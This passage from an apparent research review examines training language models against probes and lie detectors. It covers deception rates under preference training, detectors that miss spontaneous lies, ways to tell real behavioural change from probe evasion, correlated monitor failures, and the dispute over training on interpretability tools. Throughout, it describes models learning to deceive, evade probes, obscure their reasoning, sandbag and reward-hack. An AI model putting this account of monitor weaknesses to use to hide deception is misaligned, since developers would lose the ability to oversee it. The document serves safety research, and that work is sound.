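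Some of the earlier deception rates were probably too low. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that GPT-4o, following Cundy and Gleave's instructions, judged many omissions and evasive answers to be truthful. For one 8-billion-parameter model trained at a TPR of 70%, the measured deception rate rose from 57.5% to 74% under stricter instructions. The two sets of instructions led to different verdicts on 33 answers. A person who labelled these answers without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter one in 28 cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not rejudge any DPO models, so the DPO figure of under 25% may also be too low.

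SOLiD-Defer did better than before, matching SOLiD at high TPRs even with a borrowed detector that flagged about half of all truthful answers. Part of the reason is that when a detector flags half the truthful answers, they receive an average reward of 0 under SOLiD-Defer, while random lies receive an average of −0.97 at a TPR of 99%. A model that can't predict the detector therefore has no reason to switch to lying.

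### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave fitted and used their detector on the same kind of data. Developers will often lack labelled lies for their own task and have to use a detector fitted to other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with detectors fitted to MASK (questions that put the model under pressure to deceive) and TrueFalseFacts (simple factual statements). Both led to about as little undetected deception as the original DolusChat detector, but with many more false alarms. At a TPR of 90%, the DolusChat detector flagged 0.3% of truthful answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. The detectors fitted to other data flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and the MASK detectors flagged between 43% and 67% for Qwen. With the MASK detectors on Qwen, experts would have to read about half of the truthful answers, which would remove most of the savings.

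The detector's accuracy depended on who wrote the answers, even when the questions were the same. DolusChat's answers are short and come from other models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used a detector fitted to those answers on longer ones from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers at high true positive rates. Refitting the detector to Llama's own answers mostly solved this.

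A more serious weakness is that the detectors missed most of the lies that models told without being asked to. To collect deceptive answers in the models' own words, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually instructed them to deceive. But 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of the 2,928 from the 70-billion-parameter model came without any such instruction. The detectors ranked an instructed lie above a truthful answer to the same question 90–100% of the time, but they did so for spontaneous lies only 53–72% of the time, where chance is 50%. At the usual cut-off, they flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

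Both rates are far below one third. If a cheap labeller preferred such lies, a model would gain from telling them even if it knew nothing about the detector. However, many of the lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. It may reflect where the judge draws the line between honest and deceptive answers as much as any fault in the detector. Either way, a TPR measured on instructed lies is weak evidence of how well the detector catches lies of this kind.

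### Recommendations and limits

Cundy and Gleave recommend using lie detectors in labelling only if the detector has a true positive rate above 90% on relevant data, training is strongly regularised towards a trusted, honest model, and there is extra monitoring that is not used for labelling. They also prefer off-policy methods such as DPO. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that developers should above all prioritise varied, representative data for the detector, and should fit the detector to the model's own answers if training will use those answers.

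Some of this advice may be hard to follow at the largest scale. Cundy and Gleave kept their models honest with strong regularisation, but they point out that developers of reasoning models use ever smaller KL penalties, so this may not be practical there. Preference training has also become a smaller part of post-training, as developers rely more on rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. Neither group tested reasoning models.

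The labellers are the least realistic part of the set-up. Real people don't prefer undetected lies at a fixed rate of 73%, and one person usually compares both answers side by side, whereas here each answer goes to a different labeller. Every pair in DolusChat also contains one lie and one truthful answer, so the data doesn't show which of two honest answers is more useful. Cundy and Gleave say this removes the main reason for using cheap labellers, which is that they can tell good honest answers from bad ones.

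DolusChat also favors simpler monitors, because the information the assistant conceals always appears in the conversation. A language model that reads the whole text can therefore spot the lie, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect it to do so better than a probe. A probe would be most useful for detecting lies about information that the model has but the text doesn't contain, and neither group tested SOLiD on such lies.

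## Testing whether the network changed or only the reading

A probe's score can fall during penalised training for four different reasons:

- The unwanted behaviour has stopped or become rarer.
- The behaviour continues, but the network now encodes the property where the probe does not read it.
- The network writes different text, and the probe misreads it.
- Training has destroyed features that the network needed, and the behaviour went with them.

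Several of these reasons can be true at once. Models rewarded for behaviour that a probe detects have learned to evade the probe, so a developer needs evidence before accepting the first reason.

### Checking the behaviour

The most direct way to test whether the network changed is to measure its behaviour with a tool that played no part in training. Such independence can be hard to get. Wehner and Fritz, for example, used the same text classifier to label the data for fitting their probes and to count toxic replies at the end. If the classifier misses some kind of insult, the probes probably learned to miss it too, and the final count would leave it out.

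A single harmfulness score can also mislead, because gibberish counts as harmless. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* sorted replies into eight categories, using simple rules to detect disrupted text from signs such as repeated phrases. This revealed garbled replies to harmful prompts. In the honesty runs, the answers stayed coherent, and the model challenged false premises or disclosed what it had previously concealed.

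They also tried to undo the training by removing the direction associated with refusal. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.76 in the ordinary Llama 3 8B, but changed by at most 0.07 in models trained against updated probes. Those models hardly ever refused explicitly, so the attack may have removed a direction they didn't rely on.

### Separating the text from the network

Behavioural measures are weakest for properties that hardly show in the text, such as whether a false answer was a lie. Here it helps to split the change in the probe's score into two parts. Let s(N, y) be the average score that the original probe gives when network N processes replies y. Training turns N into N′ and the replies into y′, so

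s(N′, y′) − s(N, y) = [s(N, y′) − s(N, y)] + [s(N′, y′) − s(N, y′)]

A developer computes the first bracket by running the new replies through a frozen copy of the original network, so that only the text differs. The second bracket compares the two networks on the same text. If most of the fall is in the second bracket, the network now represents the same text differently. If most of it is in the first, the network writes differently, but only a measure of the behaviour can show whether the replies are better or the probe is misreading them.

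The training probe is still worth running, as long as the developer checks its AUC as well as its average score. A lower average with an unchanged AUC suggests a uniform shift. If the AUC on a fixed set of labelled texts also falls, the probe's direction no longer separates those texts as well. A held-out probe usually uses a somewhat different direction. If it still correctly flags bad replies that the training probe now passes, the training probe has stopped working.

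Retraining the probe tests whether the property is still readable at all. This requires a fixed set of labelled texts, because a network that rarely writes toxic replies provides few positive examples of its own. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used four datasets, one unrelated to training or evaluation. For Llama, the new probes' AUCs on all four datasets were within 0.02 of those for the original model.

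A new probe's accuracy after training needs to be compared with its accuracy on the original model. On the benchmark used to measure Qwen3-14B's honesty, a new probe reached an AUC of only 0.73 before the model was trained, and 0.69 or 0.72 afterwards. With 100 examples of each kind, an AUC in this range has a standard error of nearly 0.04, so the test could have missed a moderate loss.

A high AUC from a retrained probe doesn't show that the behaviour continues, because a network can represent harmful content without producing it. When one of the trained Llama models answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe, a new probe gave the reply a low average score but still scored the word "bomb" highest. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in ordinary fine-tuning, which suppresses behaviour quickly while representations drift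 slowly. The researchers made the test harder than usual by fitting their probes only on sequences that followed the rules fine-tuning had kept, then testing them on rules it had deleted. High accuracy therefore required the network to represent both in the same way.

A low AUC is harder to interpret because another kind of probe may still succeed, as the leakage after adversarial training showed. But sometimes the network has removed the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a training objective that makes activations resemble a reconstruction of them from what a probe can recover. The network can satisfy this objective by removing whatever the probe can't recover, and retrained probes then lose accuracy too.

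Measuring task performance helps detect this kind of damage only if the tasks cover the inputs where the penalty acts. The models that wrote garbled replies to harmful prompts kept at least 95% of their original performance on three standard benchmarks.

### Why the comparison needs a control run

Ordinary training, with no probe penalty, can make a probe fail. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes for four properties to two language models, froze the probes, and ran the same test texts through updated versions of the models. None of the updates involved training against a probe.

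When an update only stored the weights at lower precision, the probes' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. After fine-tuning with small added weight matrices, it fell that far in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method, and ended below 0.70 in about one case in seven. Across all updates, probes for personal information degraded most often (57% of cases), and probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones degraded least often (8%).

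The information had mostly survived. In the 42 cases where Duan fitted new probes, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones, which needs no labels, also repaired the old probes in all 111 cases that needed it, though a probe only had to recover at least half the lost AUC to count as repaired. A developer could use the same method after penalised training, but it may not work as well when the training has optimised against the probe.

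*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that probes degraded after refusal training, but not to a comparable degree after a reduction in numerical precision. By contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harmfulness probes transfer unchanged to two successors of each of four models. How much a probe degrades depends on the property it detects and on the training, so the developer has to measure it in each case.

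The control run should use the same data, number of steps and KL penalty, with λ set to zero. Suppose a held-out probe's AUC is 0.95 before training, 0.86 after penalised training and 0.88 after the control run. The penalty then accounts for about 0.02 of the fall, and ordinary training for the other 0.07. The 0.02 may be noise unless it recurs across several seeds. If the two trained models produce very different replies, the probe's AUC should be compared on fixed texts.

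### Reading the results together

The table applies when the training probe's average score has fallen on the trained network and the control run shows no similar change. "Frozen copy" means the original probe's score on the new replies when the original network processes them.

| Unwanted behaviour | Frozen copy | Training probe's AUC | Retrained probe's AUC | Task performance | Most likely reading |
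|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds | The network behaves better and still represents the property |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Holds | Holds | Holds | All activations have shifted past the cut-off |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | Holds | Holds | The network encodes the property along other directions |
| Unchanged | Falls | Holds or falls | Depends on the labels | Holds | The replies have changed and the probe misreads them |
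| Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Training has destroyed useful features |

Suppose a developer penalises toxicity, and the average probe score falls from 0.50 to 0.10. The new replies score 0.47 on the frozen copy, so the change in the text accounts for 0.03 of the drop and the change in the network for 0.37. In the control run, the change in the network accounts for a drop of only 0.02. Human readers call 38% of replies toxic, compared with 40% before training and 39% in the control run. The training probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.94, and a retrained probe gets 0.95. Task accuracy is unchanged. These results match the second row, where the penalty shifts the activations but barely reduces toxicity.

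In another invented case, a developer penalises lies by a customer-service assistant. The score falls from 0.40 to 0.12, and the frozen copy gives 0.14, so this time the text accounts for −0.26 and the network for only −0.02. The assistant writes differently but is almost as dishonest as before. Experts who compare the replies with the company's records find lies in 26% of them, down from 31% before training. The other results suggest success, because task accuracy has held, a held-out probe also rates the replies as honest, and a language model judge finds lies in 8%, down from 30%. A retrained probe has an AUC of 0.97 with the judge's labels and 0.70 with the experts' labels.

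### Labels after training

The last two figures differ because a retrained probe learns to reproduce its labels, including any errors. Suppose, in the same invented case, that 260 of 1,000 replies are lies and the judge labels 80 of them as lies. A probe that flags exactly those 80 has a true positive rate of 100% by the judge's labels, but only 31% against all 260 lies. Refitting the probe on more of the judge's labels would not reveal the problem.

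Toxicity is fairly easy to label because a reader can usually recognise an insult, but whether a false statement is a lie also depends on what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, meaning deliberate attempts to create a false belief. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may only be reacting to the name, and a model that plays a lying secret agent may be writing fiction.

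A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think Gemini may have been sincere, in which case a "lie" label would be wrong. Labels based on a model's written reasoning avoid some of these problems, but they count deception as honest when the reasoning leaves it out.

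Fine-tuning makes this worse, because it can change beliefs too. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. In seven existing families of models built to hide something, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. So they trained 13 new models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief. Three detectors that did not read this reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50–0.65 on the new models' lies. A judge that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that appear there. They acknowledge some circularity, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection.

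One way around the problem is to use statements that contradict something earlier in the same text, because their labels don't depend on which model is reading. *Telling FIBS* fitted probes mainly to such examples, then tested them on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. In one test, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other, and the probe separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.995.

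For a model trained to underperform at mathematics, the probe's AUC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suggest that without the example, the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal. If so, the probe was working and the labels were wrong. A developer who retrains a probe after a penalty could have the same difficulty telling whether a low AUC comes from the probe or the labels.

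### Monitors that fail together

The held-out probe in the second invented case passed the dishonest replies because it had the same blind spot as the training probe. How much this matters depends on how strongly the two probes' errors are correlated. Suppose each misses a share p of bad replies, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Among the replies that the training probe misses, the held-out probe then misses a share

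p + ρ(1 − p)

If the training probe and a held-out probe each miss 10% of bad replies, the held-out probe also misses 10% of the bad replies that the training probe misses when their errors are independent. That share rises to 29% when the errors have a correlation of 0.21 and to 60% when the correlation is 0.56. After training, the remaining bad replies may be mostly ones that the training probe misses, so at the higher correlation a held-out probe that once caught 90% of bad replies might catch only 40% of those that remain.

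Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better and recorded each judge's errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. The effective number of independent judges is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation, which gives about 3.5 for these ten. This formula describes how much statistical information the votes contain, and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

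*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. Hossain and colleagues, however, saw almost no difference between leading models from the same company and those from different companies, so choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a separate class of grading model, so using a different type of judge may not help much either.

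Two probes on the same layer, fitted to labels from the same classifier, have even more in common than these judges do. Probes with very different weights can still make the same errors, although Wehner and Fritz take the low cosine similarity between their probes' weights as a sign that the probes are less likely to fail together. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the probes with w = (2, 0) and w = (0, 2) have a cosine similarity of zero, yet before training they give every input the same score. If a new kind of toxic reply is at (−1, −1), where the harmless replies are, both probes miss it. The second probe would help only if training moved the first coordinate and left the second unchanged.

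Probes fitted to the same data can also learn the same accidental features. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) fitted deception probes to role-playing scenarios and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Restricting a probe to 8–15 well-chosen directions made it nearly as good as one fitted to the new data, but finding those directions required labels from that data. Probes that read the same token can fail together too. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo sharply disturbs activations at one token and that the effect fades within a few more, so a probe that reads slightly later may still work.

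A held-out monitor is more informative if it differs from the training probe in data, source of labels and method. Kramár and colleagues found some evidence that probes and language models make partly different errors. A system that used a probe for clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to a language model had a lower error rate than either alone, though the error bars were wide. But neither monitor had been a training target. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda lists as an open question whether training against a probe also breaks very different tools, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

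## The dispute over training on interpretability tools

A held-out monitor is useful only if developers keep it out of training, and AI safety researchers disagree about how many interpretability tools to keep out. Some want to ban training with any tool that reads a model's internals. Others think such training could make models safer under the right conditions, and that research is needed to find those conditions.

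In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed using transparency tools during training. One of the best-known objections came in 2022 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety theorist, who wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that penalising the thoughts a detector flags as unaligned selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

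*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes that passage alongside a 2025 rule from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. If a model produces an output X by some method M, and a technique T analyses M, Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on X. He calls training on M or T "the most forbidden technique", because developers use T to detect misbehaviour, and a model trained on T learns to defeat it.

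Yudkowsky claims that training against interpretability tools pushes models toward hiding what the tools detect, which is hard to dispute. How much of the training pressure leads to hiding is an empirical question, and so is whether developers will rapidly lose sight of the model's thinking, as Mowshowitz predicts. Experimental results so far have been mixed. Models trained against a frozen probe kept giving harmful replies that new probes could still detect, while probe penalties in the reward nearly eliminated cheating in several coding experiments.

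### A test that training uses up

Many safety researchers want to reserve interpretability tools for testing, as machine learning researchers do with held-out data. Developers would train a model on its behaviour, then use the tools to look inside it for problems that the behaviour doesn't show. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) links this plan to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If developers have already used a tool's output in training and the tool then detects no problems, the model may only have learned to pass the test.

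Training on an interpretability tool can backfire even when it improves the models. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of every 100 candidate models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. A tool kept out of training flags 16 of those 20, along with 4 of the 80 sound models. Of the 80 models that pass, 4 are misaligned, or 5%. If the developers instead train on the tool, suppose this fixes half of the misaligned models, but the tool catches only 1 of the remaining 10. At the same false alarm rate, about 95 models pass, and 9 of them are misaligned, up from 4, which is nearly 10%.

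Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many models it fixes and how much accuracy the tool loses. If the tool had still caught 8 of the 10 models the training didn't fix, only 2 would have got through, and the training would have been worth it. Researchers can measure both quantities for toxicity or for cheating on tests. They can't yet measure them for strategic deception, the property critics care about most, because they lack reliable labels for it.

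A developer who keeps a tool out of the loss but discards every model it flags, training another until one passes, still selects for models that the tool misses. This selection pressure is weaker than that of a probe penalty, because a pass-or-fail verdict on a whole model provides at most one bit of information, while the penalty provides a score for every answer in every batch.

The potential harm from spoiling these tools grew during 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work that can be useful immediately or within 18 months. Anthropic is basing production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, often to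 find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

One reason for the change is that reading a model's outputs and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) may catch less than it used to. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect the trend to continue. They found that base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write in their chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how easily a model can be monitored. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's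 own tests, several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that already uses activation probes as its first layer, before reviews by language models and people. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, both sides of the dispute will have a stronger case. Developers will lose more if training against these probes makes them unreliable, but they will also have more reason to want a training signal from inside the model.

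### Why single out internals?

Nanda's main reply, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, is that all training optimises some stand-in for what the developer wants. By convention, developers accept training on a model's behaviour, frown on training on its chain of thought, and rarely bother with training on its internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to draw the lines there. Training on behaviour also has the problem that Yudkowsky described. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, for example, training on preference labels that missed some lies could teach a model to tell those lies.

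A critic replied in the comments that the lines between training on outputs, chain of thought and internals follow the order of causes. Internals come first, then the chain of thought, then outputs, so a developer who trains on outputs can still check the two earlier stages. A developer who trains on internals and stops seeing bad behaviour has no earlier stage to check. On this view, internals can be as good a proxy as any other and still be the wrong one to train on.

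Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools. Nonlinear probes may still work if linear ones break, and activation oracles may still work if all probes break. Damage to a probe for one concept may also leave probes for other concepts intact. Whether damage spreads between tools or concepts is an empirical question, and most of the evidence so far concerns new linear probes, so it is a weak guide to how very different tools would perform.

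Another commenter guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse than a penalty in the loss, because a gradient through one probe mostly breaks that probe, while a model trained on rewards might learn to evade probes in general. Fel and colleagues' results on fixed texts suggest the opposite, since the original probe lost much more accuracy when the gradient passed through it. But the commenter could be right about models that evade probes by changing what they write. A model that learns to describe cheating as sound engineering may mislead every probe applied to that description, including those the developer kept out of training.

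The same discussion included a precedent for training on probes. A reward model with a linear final layer is roughly a probe on its own last layer, and developers have trained against such models without obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is normally a separate network that reads finished text, which makes it resemble a probe on a frozen copy of the model. Its use therefore provides little evidence about probes that read the activations of the model being trained.

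Nanda defends some uses more strongly than others. Besides worrying about regularly retrained probes, he is more concerned about passing gradients through a probe than about using its output as a reward. He also expects less damage when the aim is unrelated to safety, such as writing code with fewer needless error handlers or adapting answers better to a user's culture. Preventing reward hacking falls in between, because it makes a model both safer and more useful but might make deception in general harder to detect.

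His argument about the path of least resistance supports this ranking. A model can write tidier code without defeating a probe, so tidier code is probably the easier way to lower the penalty. The argument is weakest where deception gets more reward than honesty, which is also where a developer most needs a lie detector.

### Beliefs that the reward can't change

Byrnes accepts the objection for language models. He thinks that using an interpretability tool in their training in the obvious way is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless the tools become thorough enough to detect every bad thought. His argument applies to any tool whose score affects the reward, whether the score comes from a linear probe or from a team of researchers who study the activations for a week and then rate them for scheming from 0 to 10.

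Byrnes makes an exception for a learner built more like a human brain. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see the friend. From this he infers that the brain's reward system responds to activity inside the brain's learned model of the world, and that the brain therefore already uses a form of training on internals.

In his simplified picture, beliefs and desires are separate. The vector h stands for beliefs, as it does for other activations, and desires are a linear score u·h, which is high for plans that seem good. Prediction errors train the weights that compute h, while rewards train only u. A probe can then read h and change the reward without producing a gradient that trains h to evade the probe. Language models lack this division, because reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights that compute the activations.

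On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a correction about a learner that already has two deceptive plans, A, which triggers the probe, and B, which doesn't. Nothing pushes the learner's beliefs to produce B, but if the learner happens to try B, the reward will make it more common. A plan partway between A and B may earn a partial reward, so learning can also reach B in small steps.

An invented example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose deceptive plans A and B each earn 1, an honest plan earns 0.5, and the probe penalty subtracts 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B. The totals are then 0.1 for A, 0.5 for the honest plan and 0.9 for B. If training includes a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy's odds of choosing B over the honest plan are e^(0.4/β) times the starting odds. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 55, so if B starts out 1,000 times rarer than the honest plan, it ends up about 18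 times rarer. At β = 0.05 the factor is nearly 3,000, and B ends up about three times as common as the honest plan. Training can't reinforce B if the learner never tries it or anything like it.

Running the probe on a frozen copy gives a language model part of the same protection, since training can't alter the activations the probe reads. But those activations show only how the original model interprets the text, without anything the model has learned since. In Byrnes's design, by contrast, the probe reads beliefs that the learner is still using and improving.

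One commenter suggested building the division into neural networks with gradient routing, which restricts chosen updates to chosen parameters. Updates based on a probe's score would then change only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter was unsure whether such parameters exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable. Byrnes calls the approach "not-obviously-doomed" and leaves open whether it is viable.

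### Choosing what a model learns from its data

Goodfire's researchers used probe scores to reward a model for correcting its own errors. Goodfire also has a broader plan, which it calls intentional design. Ordinary training teaches a model everything its data implies, wanted or not. In Goodfire's example, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in pirate speak gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate.

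To see what an update would teach, Goodfire breaks it down using a sparse autoencoder. For each feature i, it computes

attribution = average over tokens of f_i · (v_i · g)

where f_i is how active the feature is, v_i is its direction and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. A feature gets a large attribution if it is active in the text and the update pushes strongly along its direction. Each feature also has an automatically written label, so a developer could keep the mathematics and discard the pirate speak. Goodfire imagines a language model doing this for every training example, guided by a written set of principles.

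Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient isn't enough, because the model learns another way to produce what the data rewards. Goodfire therefore makes "not fighting backprop" its guiding principle. It names CAFT, preventative steering and gradient routing among its inspirations, and says that some of its own modifications to the gradient have kept working in its experiments so far.

Developers can select only the components they can identify. If the labels miss or misdescribe part of what a model learns from an update, unwanted behavior can still get through, as misalignment did in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer training runs. Goodfire acknowledges that sparse autoencoders miss some of the structure in activations and that the meaning of a model's components may drift during training.

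The pirate example is also an easy case, because the mathematics doesn't depend on the pirate speak. If deception itself earns reward, removing the deceptive part of the update sacrifices some of that reward, and selection starts to look like fighting gradient descent again. Goodfire says that reinforcement learning makes unintended lessons harder to anticipate, because developers can't read the data in advance.

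### What has to stay out of training

A compromise would allow training on some internal measures but not others. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that developers should never train on the measures they rely on to check alignment, or on anything remotely similar.

Monitors that make different errors at first may still be similar enough to degrade together once training targets one of them. To find out, a developer has to train a model against one monitor and check whether the other also gets worse.

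Goodfire proposes dividing the tools by how much compute they need. Tools used in training must need little because they run constantly, while a final check before deployment can be slow and thorough. For example, sparse autoencoders might be used in training, while activation oracles and automated interpretability agents are reserved for the final check. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be of one another. It also says all such solutions are hypothetical and need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

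Training on one tool can still let more misaligned models through, even when a second tool is fully independent. In the earlier example, suppose a second tool catches 80% of misaligned models, makes errors unrelated to the first tool's, and is unaffected by the training. Then 0.8 misaligned models per 100 pass both tests if developers keep both tools out of training, compared with 1.8 if they train on the first. Training on the first tool would reduce the risk only if it left fewer than about 4.4 misaligned models per 100, instead of 10.

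A probe may be a better training target than a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Developers can fit new probes to other data, other layers or the trained model, but if training moves a plan out of the written reasoning, no monitor of that reasoning will find it. A probe penalty also lets people keep checking the chain of thought themselves, unless the model changes its text to evade the probe. This advantage will shrink if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

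The arguments for using internals, together with the experiments on rewards and labels, suggest four conditions for training on a probe:

- The model can earn a good reward without the unwanted behaviour.
- No gradient passes through the probe into the activations it reads.
- The probe penalty outweighs what the unwanted behaviour earns, and a KL penalty keeps the model near an honest starting point.
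- At least one monitor stays out of training, and the developer has checked that it doesn't fail together with the training probe.

The first condition depends on the task. A developer can arrange the second by design, and can tune the third if they can measure the behaviour. The fourth is the hardest to establish for strategic deception, because checking whether two lie detectors fail together requires examples of lies obtained without using either one.

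### Burden of proof and commercial pressure

Critics also doubt that companies would respect such conditions. In the comments on Nanda's post, one argued that AI companies treat a useful method as harmless until somebody shows otherwise. The commenter's main example was the chain of thought. Anthropic originally trained against it, and OpenAI had to write a paper arguing that this leads models to obfuscate. The commenter expected companies to adopt a penalty on internals if it seemed to solve reward hacking, even without a held-out detector they could trust, and called this an "inverted burden of proof".

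Nanda replied that showing obfuscation would be easy, and that he would probably give the project to a junior researcher. But he thought critics would also have to show that the method fails at its purpose or breaks a tool developers need. They could do this for the chain of thought because it is easy to read and clearly useful. In February 2026, Nanda thought internals had not yet proved important for anything except probes that detect misuse. That reply is weaker now that Lindsey describes monitors in production and investigations of real incidents that depend on reading internals.

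Nanda also expected that nobody would train on internals soon without large gains, because he thought the highly optimised training systems at frontier companies would make internals so awkward to use. A commenter estimated that the changes would take a few days. Nanda conceded that adding a probe score to the reward would be only "fairly annoying", since a developer could run the finished answers through the model a second time, but he thought companies would still resist adding complexity to expensive training runs. The engineering can quickly become easier, so this difficulty gives limited protection.

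One critic's commercial concern was that Goodfire would sell these methods to frontier developers. The critic couldn't see how else its investors expected to earn more than $1.2 billion in future profits. Nanda thought this was a poor business plan. There are only about five potential customers, and each could redo the research itself, so he didn't expect any of them to pay more than about $25 million. He considered companies that fine-tune open models a more likely market, and said he was fairly sure, from conversations with Goodfire, that frontier training wasn't its main plan.

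This addresses the concern about one company's revenue but does little to address the broader one. If a frontier developer can cheaply reproduce the research, it can adopt the method whether or not Goodfire sells it. The case against doing the research at all therefore assumes that the method would do more harm than good if companies used it, and that publishing results makes companies more likely to use it. Experiments can test the first assumption, but training small models in a laboratory won't settle the second, which is a forecast about how companies will act under competitive pressure.
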